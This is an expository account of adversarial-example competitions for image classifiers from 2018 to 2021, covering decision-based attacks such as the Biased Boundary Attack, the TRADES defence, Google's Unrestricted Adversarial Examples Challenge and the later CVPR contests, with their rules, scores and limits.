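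The team ttbrunner, from the Munich research institute fortiss, changed the random steps of the Boundary Attack in two ways. First, they replaced independent noise in every pixel with Perlin noise, a cloud-like pattern from computer graphics. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) reasoned that smooth patterns should work better because the leading defences of 2017 had filtered out fine-grained noise. Second, they shifted each random step towards the gradient of a substitute model. If the substitute poorly matches the target model, the attack only slows down, whereas a pure transfer attack fails.

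The original Boundary Attack reached a median distance of 20.2 against the top five models in the targeted track. Perlin noise lowered it to 15.1, and the substitute gradients lowered it further to 9.5. These distances are evidently for pixel values between 0 and 1, so 9.5 is equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 22 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Smooth noise was surprisingly effective even without a real search. As a test, the team entered the untargeted track with a program that only guessed random perturbations and reduced their size after each success. Its median distance was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, and the latter was enough for a place in the top ten. The five best scores on the leaderboard of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* range from 1.600 to 2.293, although they may have been measured against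 different models.

### Why transfer still dominated

According to Brunner and colleagues, most of the winning attacks were transfer attacks that used large groups of adversarially trained networks. Even the two random searches used substitute models. The evolutionary attack took its starting image from a transfer attack on one of the organisers' baseline models, and ttbrunner used two such models for its gradients.

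The small query budget probably explains this. Brunner and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on a standard ImageNet network and counted how often each came within a fixed L2 distance of the original image.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from one substitute | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 10% | 48% | 85% |

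The transfer attack either worked almost immediately or failed, while the random searches kept improving with more queries. At the contest's limit of 1,000 queries, transfer beat the original Boundary Attack, but at 5,000 it was well behind. The substitute in this test was weak and had no adversarial training, so the contest's stronger substitutes would have done better. Still, a contest that allowed 10,000 queries might well have had different winners.

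### TRADES, the winning defence

Petuum-CMU won the defence track with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) describe in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by dividing a model's errors under attack into two kinds. The model mislabels some images even without an attack. It labels others correctly, but they lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a permitted perturbation can push them across.

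Reducing a classifier's errors on unaltered inputs can increase its errors under attack, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give the example of points on a line whose correct label alternates between "positive" and "negative" at intervals of ε. A classifier that has learned the pattern makes no mistakes on unaltered points, but an attacker who may move each point by ε can fool it every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise its error rate.

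TRADES therefore gives each kind of error its own term. Training looks for the network f that minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

over the training images x with their true labels y. L measures how far two sets of predictions differ, and x′ can be any version of x within the permitted distance. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the network if some small perturbation changes its answer, whether or not that answer was right. Ordinary adversarial training has a single term, which compares the network's answer on the altered image with the true label.

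At each training step, the program searches for a harmful x′ by adding a little random noise to x and then taking several gradient steps that increase the difference between the two predictions. It needs the noise because the second term and its gradient are both zero at x.

The number λ sets the balance between accuracy under attack and accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a white-box attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and an L∞ limit of about 8, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.0% for ordinary adversarial training. Extending the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered TRADES's accuracy only to 56.4%, so its advantage did not come from stopping the attack early.

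For the contest, the team trained three networks of different sizes in this way and combined their outputs, giving half the weight to the largest. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 11.41% over the second-placed team, but they compare mean distances, whereas the official score was a median.

The other two leading defences also used adversarial training. Wilson, a team from Tsinghua University, trained its networks on a mixture of white-box and transfer attacks. JeromeR trained on the closest adversarial examples that DDN could find. None of the top defences used a denoiser, the method that had won in 2017.

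### How much robustness the contest produced

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues compared the three winning defences with two baselines, an unprotected ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They used the five baseline attacks from the first round, the five winning untargeted attacks, and four gradient attacks with full white-box access.

The winning defences did substantially better than the baselines against both sets of query-limited attacks. They kept only a small part of this advantage against the white-box attacks, so the contest had mostly produced models that are hard to fool with 1,000 queries, a weaker property than general robustness. TRADES did better than ordinary adversarial training in the white-box tests on CIFAR-10, but those tests used different images from the contest's and a fixed L∞ limit.

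The attacks had also improved, and with 1,000 queries the winning ones came much closer to white-box results than the baseline attacks had. Brendel and colleagues concluded that hiding a model's gradients and limiting queries does not make a deployed system safe. But to fool the winning defences on pictures of a lighthouse and a bus, the best untargeted attacks had to make clearly visible changes, though not large enough to mislead a person. The targeted attacks needed much larger changes, some of which contained recognisable dog faces or pieces of pizza.

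Tiny ImageNet also limits the results. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and have 22 times fewer values than those used in 2017, so a random search has far fewer directions to try. Later research has provided little to compare the scores with. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares nine recent methods for balancing accuracy and robustness and notes that most were published without results on Tiny ImageNet. The ranking by L2 distance also does not show which model would resist best under an L∞ limit, the more common test for defences.

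### Decision-based attacks and TRADES since 2018

Researchers have since made decision-based attacks much more efficient. Many newer methods search for the direction in which the image has to move the least before its label changes. An attacker can measure this distance for any direction, as JeromeR's program did. By comparing the distances for slightly different directions, the attacker can estimate a gradient from labels alone and use it to find a direction with a shorter distance.

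*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added momentum to this search, and the resulting attack needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods. A stronger version also uses gradients from substitute models, so the combination that did well in 2018 is still useful. Shuyu Cheng, a co-author, had entered the contest as csy530216.

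Targeted attacks now work with query budgets close to the contest's. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries under an L∞ limit, and found that much of the difficulty is finding any direction that leads to the target class. On ImageNet, a direction based on a picture from another class reached the target class 0.5% of the time, while one based on a picture from the target class reached it 10.1% of the time. The paper's attack therefore tries many varied directions of the second kind, with one query each, and refines the first that works. It had the highest success rate at all four budgets, including against models trained with TRADES.

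TRADES remains a standard method. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it as one of three basic training methods for testing a new defence, and *SORA* (2026) includes it for comparison, using its inventors' recommended setting of 1/λ = 6. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), later work found that TRADES can produce gradient masking, a problem also found in earlier defences, under certain training settings.

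## Google's Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge: any clear image counts

CAAD and the Adversarial Vision Challenge both gave attackers a photograph and measured or limited how much they changed it. Google Brain's contest, announced on 13 September 2018, had no starting photograph. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explained that attackers could take new photographs, edit old ones, render 3D models or generate pictures with a neural network, as long as people could clearly tell what each image showed. The organisers published detailed rules and ran a warm-up, but the full contest apparently never opened.

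### The case against small perturbations

Brown and colleagues wanted models that never make a confident mistake, whether or not anyone is attacking them. They noted that a perturbation limit leaves out rotations and shifts, as well as guess-and-check, in which an attacker tries images until the model gets one wrong.

To show how little a limit covers, they estimated the share of all possible images that lie within an L∞ distance of 16 of some ImageNet test photograph. They assumed images of 229 by 229 pixels, or 52,441 pixels, each with 256 possible values. The limit leaves about 32 values for each pixel, and there are 40,152 test photographs. The share is therefore at most

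40,152 × (32/256)^52,441 ≈ 10^−47,354

The paper gives 10^−4494, an arithmetical slip that does not affect the conclusion. The estimate also uses one value per pixel, as in a greyscale image. With three colour values, the share would be about 10^−142,072. But nearly all possible images are random noise, which contestants could not use because it shows neither of the permitted subjects. The calculation is therefore of little use for estimating how many recognisable images fall outside the limit.

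Four months earlier, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) had used the same term, in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, for images that a neural network generates from scratch. On every dataset they tried, their images fooled classifiers defended against small perturbations more than 84% of the time. Some of these defences had been mathematically proven robust, but only against small changes to existing images.

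*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Ian Goodfellow also co-wrote, makes the argument from a security perspective. It sorts attackers by what they are free to submit and looks for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
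| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input with a certain content | Sending spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

More than fifty papers on defences had studied something close to the first row. Many cited the danger of someone subtly altering a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that such an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time. They also argued that distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it usually produces a large distance on any common measure.

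Their simplest objection involves the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model mislabels an ordinary image. Many defences make this attack more effective because they lower accuracy on unaltered images, as adversarial training did for CAAD's winning team.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its L∞ limit, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers changed only the background, leaving every digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

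### What a distance limit is good for

A practical advantage of limiting pixel changes is that a program can score millions of attacks without human review. If a photograph shows a penguin and no pixel value has changed by more than 4, the altered version still shows a penguin, so the original label still applies. Without a limit, a person has to look at each image. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that no known function can decide whether a change has preserved an image's content, and that the best substitutes are neural networks, which an attacker might fool.

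According to their paper, Goodfellow and others originally meant the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would also work elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues judged that they had not, since the best defences were trained on the limit itself and did not resist other changes. Scoring is also harder than it looks. A program can check whether a particular attack succeeded, but finding the worst perturbation within the limit is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Researchers had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

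Goodfellow's co-authors held that a model with more errors should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that what matters is whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and transfer it to other models. Whether a defence is worth its loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs then depends on how often attackers appear. In the paper's example, one defence was better than an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

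### The proposed rules

Brown and colleagues accepted the cost of human judges and designed a task to keep it low. A model had to tell birds from bicycles. People can do this reliably, and ordinary networks make no mistakes on it when not under attack, but it is too hard for a program without machine learning.

A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It could abstain on any image from an attacker, much as a voice assistant might ask for confirmation before sending a message. To rule out models that always abstain, the organisers would test each one on a secret set of clean pictures. Under the detailed rules, a model could abstain on at most 20% of these and had to label the rest without error. The paper's main text requires only 80% accuracy.

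A single confident mistake on any valid image would break the defence, whereas a defence in CAAD lost only the credit for that image. Attackers would have the defence's code, weights and even its training program.

The contest had no end date. Every few weeks, a review board of researchers would choose the most promising new defences and stake them, which meant offering a small prize for breaking each one. A team could also pay to stake its own defence. The first staked defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the total prize money, and attackers would get the other half. The organisers had not yet set the total.

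Each new defence also had to process at least one image per minute, have readable code, and either correctly label or refuse to label every adversarial image from earlier weeks. Surviving for 90 days would have shown only that nobody had found an error in that time, not that the model had none. Whether anyone finds an error depends partly on how many skilled attackers the prizes attract.

### One image from upload to verdict

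Suppose an attacker suspects that a staked defence recognises bicycles by their thin, curved metal parts. They photograph a pigeon in front of a wrought-iron gate, with the bird filling at least half of the picture. They run the defence on their own computer, and it classifies the photo as a bicycle.

An attacker can upload up to ten images a day. Every Friday night the organisers close the week's batch, publish all the images and send them to human labellers. At least three people judge whether each image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, counting toys and drawings. A labeller who answers "definitely yes" is also saying that they expect no other labeller to disagree.

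The labellers then outline the bird and confirm that it is complete, unobstructed, and a real bird, not a painting or a toy. A photorealistic computer rendering is acceptable. If one labeller thinks the gate might be part of a bicycle, the organisers reject the image, and the attacker can try again with a similar one.

If all the labellers agree, the defence counts as broken unless its makers appeal. The review board can then ask more people or decide for itself. The attacker shares the prize with anyone else who broke the same defence that week. Before awarding the large prize to a defence, the board would check every image that the labellers had rejected, in case any was valid.

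These conditions narrow the organisers' promise to accept "absolutely any image" of a bird or a bicycle. A bird half hidden by leaves or a bicycle cut off at the edge of the picture does not count, though people recognise both immediately. Brown and Olsson wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders, so even a winning model might have failed in everyday situations that a self-driving car has to handle.

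### The warm-up and a defence that cheats

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted to see models withstand three known attacks. They ran each attack on every model that entrants submitted:

- SPSA, which makes small changes within an L∞ limit. It estimates the gradient by observing how the model's probabilities respond to slight changes in the image.
- The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's labels.
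- A search through a grid of rotations and shifts.

Brown and colleagues themselves showed that passing such tests is weak evidence of robustness. They wrote a few lines of code that add random noise to each image and replace the model's probabilities with zeros and ones. The noise moves the boundary between the two labels slightly at every query, so the Boundary Attack can no longer follow it. The rounded outputs do not respond to slight changes, so SPSA has no gradient to estimate, a problem known as gradient masking. The code stopped both attacks without making the model any more robust. It did not help against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries them all.

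The main leaderboard gives each model's accuracy at 80% coverage, which means the model could set aside a fifth of the images. The organisers later added a test with common image corruptions, such as noise and blur.

| Entry | Date | Clean images | Corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
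| Google Brain, network trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A simpler leaderboard for two kinds of handwritten digits listed only Google Brain's own baselines. Neither an undefended network nor an adversarially trained one labelled any image correctly under either rotations and shifts or the Boundary Attack. Against SPSA, the adversarially trained network scored 19.6% and the undefended one 0%. An early copy of the page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, swaps these two figures, probably by mistake.

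Zhang had co-invented TRADES, the winning defence of the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Uesato had co-written the paper from which the organisers took SPSA. The name of the entry that scored 100% suggests that it used the training method from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, which fell far short of 100% against white-box attacks on ImageNet. The 100% in the warm-up is a much weaker result than it appears, because telling birds from bicycles is much easier than classifying ImageNet images, and SPSA and the Boundary Attack do not use the model's true gradients.

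### What became of the contest

The organisers wrote that they were checking Qin and Uesato's entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. There is no public sign that they launched it. They appear to have announced neither an opening nor a cancellation, and there is no known record of a staked defence or a prize. It is also not known whether they finished checking the entry.

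Brown and colleagues' code repository for the contest now belongs to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was last changed on 17 September 2020. Catherine Olsson, one of the contest's organisers, later worked on grants there, which may explain the transfer. Open Philanthropy names her as an investigator for a $265,000 grant to support Cihang Xie's research on adversarial robustness. Xie was a member of the team that won CAAD's defence track.

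### Two contests in 2021 that each used half of the design

In 2021, Tsinghua University and Alibaba organised two contests alongside the computer vision conference CVPR. Su (2021) announced them as two tracks of one competition in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*. One gave attackers access to a model's gradients but limited the perturbation, while the other hid the models but set no fixed limit. Neither final report cites Brown and colleagues, so the organisers may have arrived at these rules independently.

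| | Google's proposal | White-box contest | Unrestricted contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants submit | Attacks and defences | Attacks | Attacks |
| Access to the model | Code and weights | Outputs and gradients | None |
| Limit on changes | None | L∞ of 8 or 4 | No fixed limit |
| Who decides | At least three people, unanimously | A program | Five people per image in the final |
| Measure of success | One confident mistake | Average error rate | Number and visual quality of successful images |

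*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the white-box contest. In the final, each attack program ran against 15 adversarially trained models, including the denoising network from CAAD's winning team. The program could compute an average of up to 100 gradients per image. Its score was the models' average error rate, similar to the plain averages used in 2017. Entrants did not know which models the final would use, so they could not study a particular defence for weaknesses, which Google's rules would have allowed.

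More than 1,600 teams took part, and the top six scored between 50.887% and 51.104%. The third-placed team, S3L, found that about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible. That left only 10% on which teams could gain an advantage, which probably explains the close scores. S3L therefore began with an attack at twice the permitted size and gave up on any image on which that failed. The winners also skipped images that seemed hopeless and spent the time on the others.

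Better starting points also helped. The team BorderLine scored 46.18% in the first round with a standard many-step attack. Starting each attempt from an input already altered to push the model's outputs in a random direction raised the score to 51.76%, and further refinements raised it to 52.40%. Gains over the best existing attacks were small. According to *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), one entrant's method lowered the measured accuracy of five leading models by at most about 0.1 percentage points more than AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but it needed about a sixth as many gradient computations.

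For the unrestricted contest, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, report a more elaborate scoring system. Entrants altered ImageNet photographs to fool models they could not see. In the first two rounds, a program multiplied the success rate by two measures of how natural the images looked and how closely they resembled the originals. For the final, five people compared each successful image with its original. The final score was

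Score = Σ S × Q / 5

over all the images that fooled the model. S is 1 if a majority thought that the content was unchanged and 0 otherwise, and Q is the average rating for visual quality, with 5 as the best. With 5,000 photographs and 20 finalists, this could require up to 500,000 judgements about content alone.

The human ratings changed the ranking considerably. The team Advers fooled the model on 95.5% of the images but came fourth with 1,816 points, barely ahead of a team that succeeded on 78.4%. The winner, AdvRandom, scored 2,210 points out of a possible 5,000, and its reported average quality implies a success rate of about 78%. Hongyang Zhang was also on this team.

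AdvRandom tried L∞ limits from 4 to 64 for each photograph and used the smallest one that fooled a separate group of test networks. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) describes the method. It also reports 1,559 teams, though Chen and colleagues count only about a hundred that submitted anything.

Three of the five leading teams thus imposed an L∞ limit on themselves, although the contest was meant to do without one. The rules encouraged this by requiring entrants to start from a given photograph and measuring how closely their image resembled it. The organisers had included that measure to stop entrants from submitting ready-made pictures known to fool models, which Google's rules would have allowed. Advers tried several kinds of attack in the first round and chose small pixel changes because the program gave them higher scores.
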